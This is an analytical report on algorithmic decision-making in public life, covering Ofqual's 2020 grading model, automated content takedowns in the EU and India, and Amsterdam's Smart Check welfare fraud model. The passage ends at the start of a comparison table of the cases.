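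It then compared eleven models. Five predicted pupils' marks from their earlier exam results, three predicted their chances of reaching each grade, and three started directly from the school's past results. Ofqual and the exam boards tested each model by predicting the 2019 grades from earlier years' data and counting how often the predicted grade exactly matched the real one.

The three models that started from past results were among the most accurate, though one of the others was comparable. They were also more practical, because some of the other models failed to produce a stable solution and four exam boards had to process up to 157 qualifications in time for results day. Ofqual chose the simplest of the three after checking how the two finalists affected schools with different social and ethnic mixes.

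The test made the models look more accurate than they were because it ranked pupils by their actual 2019 exam marks, while teachers in 2020 had to rank pupils without exam marks. Ofqual's headline measure was also lenient. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen model came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. But giving every A-level candidate in 2019 a B would have come within one grade for 68% of them, and a university place can depend on a single grade.

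Ofqual also decided not to adjust grades for schools whose results had been improving. Its earlier research on GCSEs had found that only 0.8% of schools beat the national average change two years running, so it thought trends were too unreliable to project. This was reasonable for most schools, but a school that really was improving would get grades based on its weaker past results.

### How the model set a grade

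For a typical A-level class, the exam boards took these steps:

1. They calculated what share of the school's pupils had reached each grade or better in that subject over the previous three years.
2. They used national data to estimate how those earlier pupils should have done, given their GCSE results, and how this year's pupils should do.
3. They adjusted the school's past results by the difference.
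4. They handed out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order, starting at the top.
5. They adjusted the grade boundaries nationally so that overall results would be close to the prediction for the subject.

The formula for the third step, applied separately at each grade, was:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- P is the share of this year's class predicted to reach the grade or better.
- c is the share of the school's earlier pupils who did so.
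- q and p are the shares expected from the GCSE results of this year's pupils and the earlier pupils respectively.
- r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could find, using whichever was lower, this year's proportion or the earlier one.

Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking a subject, and none of the 60 who took it in the previous three years got an A\*, the top grade. Those 60 had middling GCSE results, as do 19 of this year's pupils. The other pupil's GCSE results are in the top tenth nationally, and her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A\*.

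In the national data that Ofqual used as an illustration, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A\*, compared with 0.5% of pupils in the middling group. If the boards have everyone's GCSE results, the calculation is:

- Expected A\* share for this year's class: (36.1 + 19 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 2.28%
- Predicted A\* share for the school: 0 + 1 × (2.28 − 0.5) = 1.78%

In a class of 20, the top pupil represents the first 5%, and the model gives her an A\* only if the predicted share of A\*s reaches the middle of that band, 2.5%. The predicted share is lower than that, so nobody gets an A\* and her grade falls to an A, unless the national adjustment in the last step raises it. If just one of the 60 earlier pupils, whom she may never have met, had got an A\*, the prediction would have been 3.45% and she would have got one too.

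### The exemption for small classes

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades for them. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the previous three years. For a class that stays the same size, this is one and a half times the number of pupils each year. Below 5 on this measure, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model blended those grades with the statistical prediction, and above 15 it used the prediction alone. Pupils in a steady class of three therefore received their teachers' grades, while those in a steady class of ten were graded entirely by the prediction.

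Pupils in small classes benefited because teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that exempt classes made up 8.3% of A-level entries at independent (fee-paying) schools but only 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for students over 16. Under the model, the share of entries graded A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges.

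The full exemption explains only part of that difference. Without the exempt entries, about 47.7% of independent schools' grades would still have been A or above, compared with 43.3% in 2019. The partial protection for classes of four to nine probably explains some of the rest.

Ofqual had expected the exemption to raise grades. It could have kept the national totals down by grading larger classes more harshly, but it considered this unfair to their pupils. State schools also had many small classes, in subjects such as music. Academies (state schools independent of local councils) had more exempt entries in total than independent schools.

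### Results day and the reversal

On 13 August, A-level students received grades that were slightly higher overall than in 2019. The figures in the final row below are the 2019 figures plus the official changes since then.

| Share of A-level entries | A or above | B or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 results | 25.2% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% |
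| Model's grades, 2020 | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% |
| Final grades, 2020 | 38.1% | 65.4% | 87.5% |

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% were within one grade of what the school had submitted. But about 25,000 grades fell by two or more. Because most students take several subjects, about two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered.

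The algorithm lowered 45.6% of grades at further education colleges and 41.2% at comprehensive schools, compared with 33.8% at independent schools. Ofqual found no evidence of bias against disadvantaged groups. However, it tested whether the process changed existing gaps in attainment, and a model that carries forward each school's past results is likely to pass that test.

Students protested outside the Department for Education, and the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally requested a review of the models the day after the A-level results came out. Scotland had already withdrawn its own adjusted grades. On 17 August, Ofqual let A-level students keep whichever was higher, the grade their school had submitted or the one the algorithm had calculated. It did the same for GCSE students before their results came out that week. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, left her post on 25 August.

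### The claim to be judged on one's own work

Some people had objected to the method months earlier. In an email released through a freedom of information request (*John Dickens*, Schools Week, 2021), the writer warned that the method would judge students on their school's record "and not on individual merit", and expected it to harm improving schools and entrench inequality.

In a normal year, a brilliant exam paper from a weak school still gets an A\*, even though exam boards use national predictions to set grade boundaries. The boards also adjust schools' coursework marks, but they look at the coursework first. In 2020, teachers ranked pupils on their own work, but the top pupil in the example could do nothing to get past the limit set by her school's history until she could take an exam in the autumn, after most university courses had begun.

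Students would have had the same objection if officials had applied the rule with calculators, so the objection has little to do with computers. The case against using predictions to make decisions about individuals also extends beyond this model.

Disappointment with the results could instead explain the protests. Two-thirds of A-level students had received at least one grade lower than their teachers had given them, and the reversal satisfied most of them by raising grades and lowering none. Even a fairer method would have had to lower a great many teachers' grades to keep national standards stable. But the early warning about individual merit is evidence that the objection was at least partly one of principle, because it came before anyone knew their results, though some people could guess that their school would do badly.

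A better measure might have caught the worst cases. Before results day, the exam boards had the teachers' grades, the rankings and most pupils' GCSE results. They could have counted the top-ranked pupils whom the model had marked down heavily and asked schools for evidence of those pupils' work. Reviewing the 25,000 largest reductions would have meant checking 3.5% of entries. This would have helped the most obvious victims, but the model would still have determined everyone else's grades.

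### What the teachers' grades did

The reversal meant giving up the aim of stable standards. Among students taking three A-levels, the share with three As or better rose from 17.9% in 2019 to 29.8% in 2020. The number of students with an A\* in every subject almost doubled, from 7,688 to 14,568. Students who had finished their A-levels in 2019 and applied to university a year later had to compete with students who held these higher grades.

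Teachers' grades were also unfair within the 2020 year group. Ofqual had warned that schools would apply different standards, so a pupil whose teachers followed the guidance strictly could get a lower grade than an equally good pupil elsewhere. Independent schools had gained more under the model than any other large school type, and they also gained most at the top grades in the final results. The share of their grades at A or above rose by 17.1 percentage points from 2019, compared with 9.7 points at sixth-form colleges, partly because many of their pupils were already close to an A. At grade C and above, further education colleges gained about twice as much as independent schools.

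Some evidence suggests that the model's grades were more accurate than the final grades. Each year, a sample of pupils takes the National Reference Test, a short test in English and maths, a few months before their GCSEs. In 2020, Ofqual compared whether pupils fell on the same side of three important grade boundaries in the test and in their GCSEs. The model's grades agreed with the test slightly more often than the final grades did at all three boundaries in both subjects. The only statistically significant difference was at the boundary for grade 7 in English, where agreement was 83.8% for the model and 81.3% for the final grades. The comparison can't show whether the model was more accurate for A-levels, where it lowered grades that mattered for university, but it suggests that the public rejected the model for reasons other than its average accuracy.

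### Evidence on public confidence

Ofqual's consultation before the results had suggested broad support. About 89% of respondents agreed with its aims, and 54% agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades. Respondents had chosen to take part, so they may not have been typical, and they were judging a principle before anyone had lost a university place because of it.

In its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), the regulator Ofqual promised schools that the grades would "carry the same currency" as in other years, but said it would publish the precise workings of the model only on results days. Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, said in Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* that this lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students and threatened public trust in statistics.

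The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, reviewed the grading models used across the UK. Its report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, explains that all four nations had combined teachers' judgements with past results in broadly similar ways. All four abandoned their adjusted grades that August, which suggests that the problem was not unique to Ofqual's formula.

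The Office for Statistics Regulation said in *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) that it was concerned the episode had damaged public confidence in statistical models. This is an informed judgement, not a survey result. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, it also worried that public bodies had become less willing to use such models for fear of a backlash, in which case the effect would reach agencies that had nothing to do with exams. The change in education was immediate. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, it had teachers decide the grades and did not use an algorithm to adjust them.

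## Automated content removal counted by volume

Governments and social media companies usually report their work against illegal or harmful posts by how many posts they removed, how quickly they removed them, and what share software found before any user complained. Their systems log these figures automatically, but people have to spend time judging whether each removal was right, and their judgment depends on what they think others should be allowed to say. Someone whose post disappears may not know who wanted it removed, whereas an English student whose grade was lowered in 2020 at least knew which regulator had done it.

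### Europol's referrals

Europol, the EU's police agency, set up its Internet Referral Unit in 2015 to get terrorist propaganda taken offline. An expert reads each post, decides whether it amounts to a terrorist offence and sends the company a link with reasons. The company then checks the post against its own rules and may refuse to remove it. According to Statewatch's *report on the first year of the Internet Referral Unit*, 91.4% of referrals succeeded.

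That rate shows that companies usually agreed with the police, but not that the posts were illegal, because companies judged the posts by their own terms of service. Europol's *2023 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2025) counts 16,082 items on 133 platforms, but gives neither a removal rate nor the number of mistakes.

Since 2022, national authorities in the EU have also been able to order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour. In 2023, they sent 329 orders and 35,164 voluntary referrals through Europol's new transmission system, or about 107 referrals for every order. The author of a post can challenge an order in court. After a referral, the author has to appeal to the company because it formally made the decision, even though the police started the process.

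### India's Sahyog portal

For years, only courts and two Indian ministries could order platforms to remove content, and only on narrow grounds such as national security. The Supreme Court upheld the ministries' powers in 2015 partly because the law required written reasons and a chance for the author to be heard. In 2023, the government let many more agencies, including the police, send notices about content that broke any law. A year later, it launched Sahyog, a website that carries these notices to platforms. The Wire (2026) obtained the user manual, which sets out the process:

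1. An authorised official enters a request, and the portal passes it to the platform.
2. The platform removes the post, asks for more information or explains why it can't comply.
3. The official who made the request decides whether to accept the explanation.
4. If the platform still refuses, the official can act to remove its legal protection from liability for what users post.

The people who wrote the posts have no part in this process, and the manual doesn't list them among the system's "stakeholders". A dashboard shows officials and platforms how many requests each state has made and how many links are removed, pending or refused. The manual doesn't provide for an independent check of whether the posts were unlawful.

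In February 2026, the government cut the time limit for removal from 36 hours to three. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) explains that the government also required large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove "exactly identical" copies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, connected its systems directly to Sahyog. A post that an official flags can now disappear without any Meta employee reading it, and a single order can trigger a search for copies.

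Officials sent 2,312 orders through Sahyog in the year to October 2025. Dureja reports in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* that Instagram, Facebook and YouTube received about 195,000 government orders between March and July 2026. The government's count for those months was about 298,000 web addresses. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. It attributes the increase to automatic detection of identical copies.

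Human review is possible at this volume. The 298,000 addresses come to about 1,950 a day across all platforms. At ten minutes each, about 40 people working eight-hour shifts could review them all, although companies would need night staff and speakers of many languages. A reviewer who disagreed with the police would still have little reason to refuse a request, since her employer could then lose its legal protection.

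### Who can challenge a removal

An Indian user whose content is removed first has to find out who ordered the removal. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes cases in which Meta's notices cited only a "legal request" or an automated system and offered no appeal. Meta says that in India it doesn't name the authority because of "legal obligations and regulatory considerations".

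Knowing who is named as the sender of a notice doesn't always help. X, formerly Twitter, told the journalist Sachin Gupta that police in two districts wanted his posts removed. Gupta told Singh, in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, that inspectors had sent the notices without their senior officers' knowledge. The Delhi High Court closed two digital rights groups' challenges to notices attributed to Delhi Police after X said an impostor had sent the notices, according to Webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026).

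Platforms have had little success in court. In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to Sahyog, holding that an American company could not claim free speech rights that belong to Indian citizens (JURIST, *social media platform X to challenge Karnataka High Court ruling*, 2025). X appealed, and the comedian Kunal Kamra, an Indian citizen, brought a separate case in Bombay. In July 2026, the Supreme Court paused both cases and two others after the government asked to transfer them there (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The Bombay court has since adjourned Kamra's case indefinitely.

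Two newer cases in Delhi concern the rule on identical copies. The legal news site LiveLaw brought one after Instagram took down its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. The youth wing of Congress, the main opposition party, brought the other. It argues that a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute that Meta blocked share only the name or photograph of the Congress politician Rahul Gandhi. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta opposed the petition on 3 December 2026 and the court adjourned until 18 January.

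Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, a platform must normally tell users why it removed their post and whether it used automation. Users can complain to the platform for free and then go to an independent dispute body. Platforms must also publish counts of orders, removals, complaints and reversed decisions, along with their own estimate of their automated tools' error rate. Meta (2025) published such a report on Facebook for the first half of that year.

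### What a rising count can hide

Suppose that 1% of Meta's restrictions in India are mistakes, an invented figure, and that this rate never changes:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items restricted | 41,357 | 5,440,000 |
| Correct restrictions | 40,943 | 5,385,600 |
| Mistaken restrictions | 414 | 54,400 |

The number of restrictions Meta imposed grew about 130-fold between the two periods. If 99% were correct in both, Meta would have made more mistakes in the second period than it imposed restrictions in total in the first. The same is true for any constant error rate above about 0.8%. An official who looked only at accuracy would see no change and no reason to worry.

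The total would still be 5.44 million if the error rate had instead jumped to 30%. It would also be the same whether the new restrictions covered a surge in fraudulent advertisements or lawful criticism of the police.

Searching for copies makes errors harder to predict, because a mistake in the original order is repeated with every copy removed. If 99 correct orders each lead to ten removals, and one mistaken order about a popular post leads to 990, only 1% of the orders are wrong but half of the removals are. Removing an exact match can also be a mistake. A news report about an unlawful post may include a photograph from it, and software that compares only the images would remove both.

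The February rules require human oversight and periodic checks of the tools for accuracy and bias. Publishing the results would help settle the dispute between Meta and Congress.

### Mistakes on large platforms

Social media companies are private authorities. Users accept their rules by opening an account and have no vote on them, but the companies publish more about their mistakes than Europol or the Indian government does. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers removals, appeals and restored posts, and estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

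The pandemic showed why appeals data are useful. In March 2020, platforms sent many moderators home and relied more on software. YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Appeals roughly doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. This suggests that accuracy fell, but not by how much, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million over the same period. It had too few reviewers to offer everyone an appeal, so a low number of reinstated posts would not have shown that it was making few mistakes.

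In January 2025, Meta took the opposite course and said it would rely more on user reports to find less serious violations. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that scanning automatically for every kind of violation had led to too many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the company's estimate that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta was removing millions of items a day at the time. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later.

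Meta later began publishing its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, equivalent to a fraud investigator's hit rate. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by mid-2026. The earlier estimate implied a precision of 80% to 90%, so the improvement could be large or very small. Meta had also announced a cut of more than 75% in mistakes, but only for the United States.

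Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and mistakes were random, someone who posts 50 times a month would have a 45% chance of wrongly losing at least one post in a year.

Precision is the better measure, but these figures cover only removals under Meta's own rules. They leave out removals that governments demand, such as the 5.44 million Indian restrictions, which applied to content that Meta restricted under local law although it didn't break those rules.

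Even the better measures have weaknesses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. A quarterly average can conceal such a short increase. Meta is also introducing more advanced AI to enforce its rules and to help measure prevalence. If the two systems have similar blind spots, the measurements will miss some of the posts that enforcement misses.

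### Explanations and later rule-breaking

Procedural justice theory predicts that people who feel fairly treated will be more willing to follow the rules. In *Social media governance* (2021), Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues tested this with Facebook users and found that those who considered the platform's enforcement fairer were less likely to break its rules again. But habitual rule-breakers may be more likely to call any enforcement unfair, so the result doesn't prove that fairer treatment changed anyone's behaviour.

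Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, a site where volunteers moderate each community. Users who got explanations for removals had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which suggests that a platform can still give useful reasons when it automates moderation. The study was observational, so the lower odds may reflect moderators choosing to explain removals to people who seemed likely to listen.

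Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had just removed. Only 18% accepted the removal as appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair.

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from J. Nathan Matias's *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (2019), a randomised experiment on 2,190 discussions in a large science community on Reddit. Displaying the rules at the top of a discussion raised newcomers' compliance by about eight percentage points and their participation by about 70% on average. The rules appeared before anyone commented, so the experiment is more direct evidence for displaying clear rules than for explaining removals afterwards.

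Platforms can act on these findings at scale. Meta notified users of more than 95% of eligible removals on Instagram in early 2025, up from about 79% a year earlier, according to its *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications*. With 169 million removals in the quarter, as many as eight million posts could still have been removed without the user being told.

Less rule-breaking is also an ambiguous sign of legitimacy, especially when a government requests the removal. A journalist who stops posting videos of hate speech after two police notices would count as a success in any of these studies, whether he accepted the authority of the police or was only afraid of them.

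### Complaints about too little removal

Platforms also lose public support when they leave harmful material online. In July 2026, the Indian government demanded action from Meta after the BBC reported on Instagram advertisements linked to child sexual abuse. In its reply, which The Wire quotes, Meta said it had automatically removed over four million accounts with suspicious activity related to children in the previous year. That count doesn't measure how many such accounts Meta missed.

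The central government makes a similar case for Sahyog. According to Business Today (2026), most of the unlawful content that the government's cybercrime centre flagged over two years involved international fraud, child abuse material or offences against women and children. Few people would object to removing those posts. But state authorities supplied 82% of the web addresses sent to platforms between March and July 2026, so the centre's record is weak evidence of what most of the requests targeted.

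No volume of removals will satisfy everyone when people disagree about what should be removed. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva and colleagues asked 2,564 Americans what to do with hypothetical posts containing misinformation. Most respondents preferred removing harmful falsehoods to protecting free speech, but Republicans were less willing to remove them than Democrats. A platform that removed more of these posts could therefore gain legitimacy with Democrats and lose it with Republicans.

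The evidence that Indian authorities or Meta lost legitimacy in 2026 consists of lawsuits, protests outside Meta's offices and complaints, many of them from the government's opponents. Some of the anger may have little to do with a badly chosen metric. Alt News (2026) cites an official who said that many of the orders to Instagram came while student protests were growing. If officials wanted to silence the protesters, the system did what they intended, and counting wrongful removals would not have changed their minds.

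Secrecy makes it hard for users to tell censorship from error. That July, Instagram withheld the account of the Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical protest movement, and cited a legal request. Around the same time, Meta suspended the WhatsApp account of the movement's spokesman. People familiar with the matter told The Economic Times that the suspension was an automated mistake and that no government order had prompted it (*Meta 'mistakenly' blocked CJP spokesperson's WhatsApp account amid content-blocking allegations*, 2026). Meta restored the account, but the movement's supporters had good reason to suspect the two events were connected.

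## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

In 2019, as the childcare benefits scandal was coming to light, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which new benefit applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias against any group. Unlike the savings targets behind Robodebt, these goals took account of people who would be investigated for no good reason. The city still gave up on the model in November 2023, after a pilot of a few months.

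Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the technical analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the main article from MIT Technology Review. The city handed over its code and documents as soon as the reporters asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back the totals. Officials couldn't reproduce all of their earlier figures, but Lighthouse saw no sign that they had altered any.

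### How the model chose applications

A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call the applicant in or visit their home. An investigation may delay payments. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, says more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check replaced the caseworker's first judgement. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged case deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made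 the final decision.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate score for each characteristic and adds them up. Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets or addresses contributed to her total. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) doubt that this would help someone contest a flag, because complex statistics still determine the score for each characteristic. They add that the city never made clear why it needed machine learning instead of simpler rules.

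Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could reproduce that bias. The training cases also differed from ordinary applications, since more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

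### What the fairness measure compared

The city judged fairness by comparing the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. Suppose 100 Dutch people and 50 foreigners apply, and the model wrongly flags 10 Dutch applicants and 5 foreigners. The share is 10% for both groups, so the model passes.

The denominator includes people whose applications did need investigating. If 80 of the Dutch applicants and 25 of the foreigners had nothing wrong with their applications, those Dutch applicants had a 12.5% chance of being wrongly flagged and those foreigners had a 20% chance. The measure also doesn't limit the total number of wrongful flags, so a model that wrongly flagged 40 Dutch applicants and 20 foreigners would pass.

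*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's general guide for its staff, includes a decision tree that leads staff to this measure when a model could hurt people and the concern is for everyone in a group. But staff must first decide whether they trust the labels in their data, and the tree leads those who don't to a different method. The city had admitted that Smart Check's labels were subjective, so it had reason to hesitate over that question.

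Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

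Three of the rows suggest bias against foreigners, but the third row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because their flags were more likely to be wrong. The city's measure is the share of applicants flagged (the first row) multiplied by the share of flags that were wrong (the third). To lower this measure to 13.7% for foreigners while still flagging 53% of them, the model could be wrong in only 26% of their flags, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, which would widen the gap in the third row. The city accepted this trade-off because it considered the third measure mainly about efficiency and cared more about the harm of a needless investigation.

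### Correcting the first model

In May 2022, the city tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before automating a task. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

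To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Suppose two non-Western applicants each have three addresses on file, and only one made a serious error. If that applicant counts as 0.7 of a case and the other as 1.3 (invented weights), the model learns a weaker link between having several addresses and making errors.

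After this change, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that equal results for migrants overall could still hide bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

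### The objection to being scored at all

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people including benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council asked the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

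openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, summarises the council's reasons. It considered the use of age discriminatory, thought the model processed too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The city dropped age and some other variables, but continued with the project.

The complaint about proportion would apply even to a model that never flagged anyone wrongly. The council put fraud at about 3% of applications. At that rate, 1,600 applications would include about 48 fraudulent ones, and the city would still calculate a suspicion score for the other 1,552 applicants, who had done nothing dishonest. The city's fairness measure did not address this complaint because it counted only the people the model flagged by mistake.

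The city replied, reasonably, that caseworkers already read every application for signs of trouble, and that until 2007 the department had visited every applicant at home. Smart Check was also meant to catch serious errors of any kind, not only fraud, and catching an error early can save someone from having to repay money later. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

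Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the plan from the start. She and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs, constant demands for paperwork and the suspicion recipients already felt. The council's refusal is evidence that organised representatives rejected the model, but not of how most of the city's roughly 35,000 recipients saw it. In Beetham's terms, the refusal is closer to a withdrawal of consent than to a measured fall in belief.

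Elected politicians had even less say. Members of the city council learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### The pilot

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Caseworkers, at their usual rate of about 7%, would have flagged around 110 of them. The model flagged more, so more people faced an investigation, although the article republished by Pulitzer Center doesn't give a figure. According to Lighthouse, flagged applications were about as likely to need investigation as before.

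Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low, and the training data could explain why. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores were accurate probabilities for a training set in which half the cases needed investigation, but that only 7% of real applicants did. In the training set, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. Real applicants start from odds of 7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1, which lowers the odds for that score to about 0.1 to 1, or a 9% chance of needing investigation. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

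The bias also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign applicants. A higher threshold might not have fixed this.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, if the model wrongly flagged 80 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 of them. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. Only the 22% is a real figure, and chance would be a less likely explanation if the model had made many more mistakes.

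The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is a fair description if the numbers were small. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's analysis, because more flags at the same hit rate mean more wrongful flags. Lighthouse's account is more persuasive because Lighthouse published the totals that the city supplied.

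The two accounts leave it unclear how the model compared with caseworkers. The joint article says that a human reviewed each application at the same time, but Lighthouse's technical analysis says the model fully replaced the old screening. If the model did replace it, any comparison has to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period, with different applicants.

The public register is an unreliable source on this. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do.

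### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. De Koning's team wanted about another year to test the model but could not say for certain that it wasn't discriminating. The city council endorsed the decision in April 2024.

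The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. At the projected savings, the model would have paid for itself in less than three months, but the projection assumed that the model would outperform caseworkers. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet recipients in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

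### Technical failure, wrong measure or working safeguards

The poor hit rate looks like a technical failure. The city trained the model on people whom staff already suspected, then applied it to everyone. Raising the threshold would have reduced needless investigations. More data might also have shown whether the reversed bias was real. The city could have collected that data without harming anyone by scoring applications in the background, as it had in 2022.

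The Participation Council had asked the city to stop two months before the first bias test, and a technical repair would not have resolved its objection. That objection is the best evidence that statistical fairness was the wrong measure, or at least an incomplete one. When de Zwart recommended in November 2023 that the project end, he also questioned whether a city should use AI on such vulnerable people at all. The statistics were still useful, because they exposed an uncorrected bias among caseworkers and gave officials a reason to stop the pilot.

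The decision to stop also supports the view that the safeguards worked. The city had said beforehand that the model must be unbiased and outperform caseworkers, and it stopped within months when it could not show this. Australian officials, by contrast, kept Robodebt going for more than four years after they had evidence that averaging produced wrong debts.

The formal reviews had approved Smart Check, and only the test on real applicants revealed the problem. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the decision to stop the project partly to mounting political pressure, so the same results might not have stopped a less controversial one.

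Stopping the model did not make the process fair either. In the pilot, Smart Check had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision to accept bias. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

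## Why meeting the target can cost legitimacy

Amsterdam included fairness in its targets and still did not win over the council that represents benefit recipients, so a missing measure can't fully explain every case. The table compares all seven cases.

| Case | Stated metric | Met? | Errors borne by citizens | Legality | Contestability | Evidence of lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Budgeted savings of $4.77 billion | No, net loss of $565 million | False debts | Unlawful | Appeals fixed single debts, not the method | Testimony, no survey |
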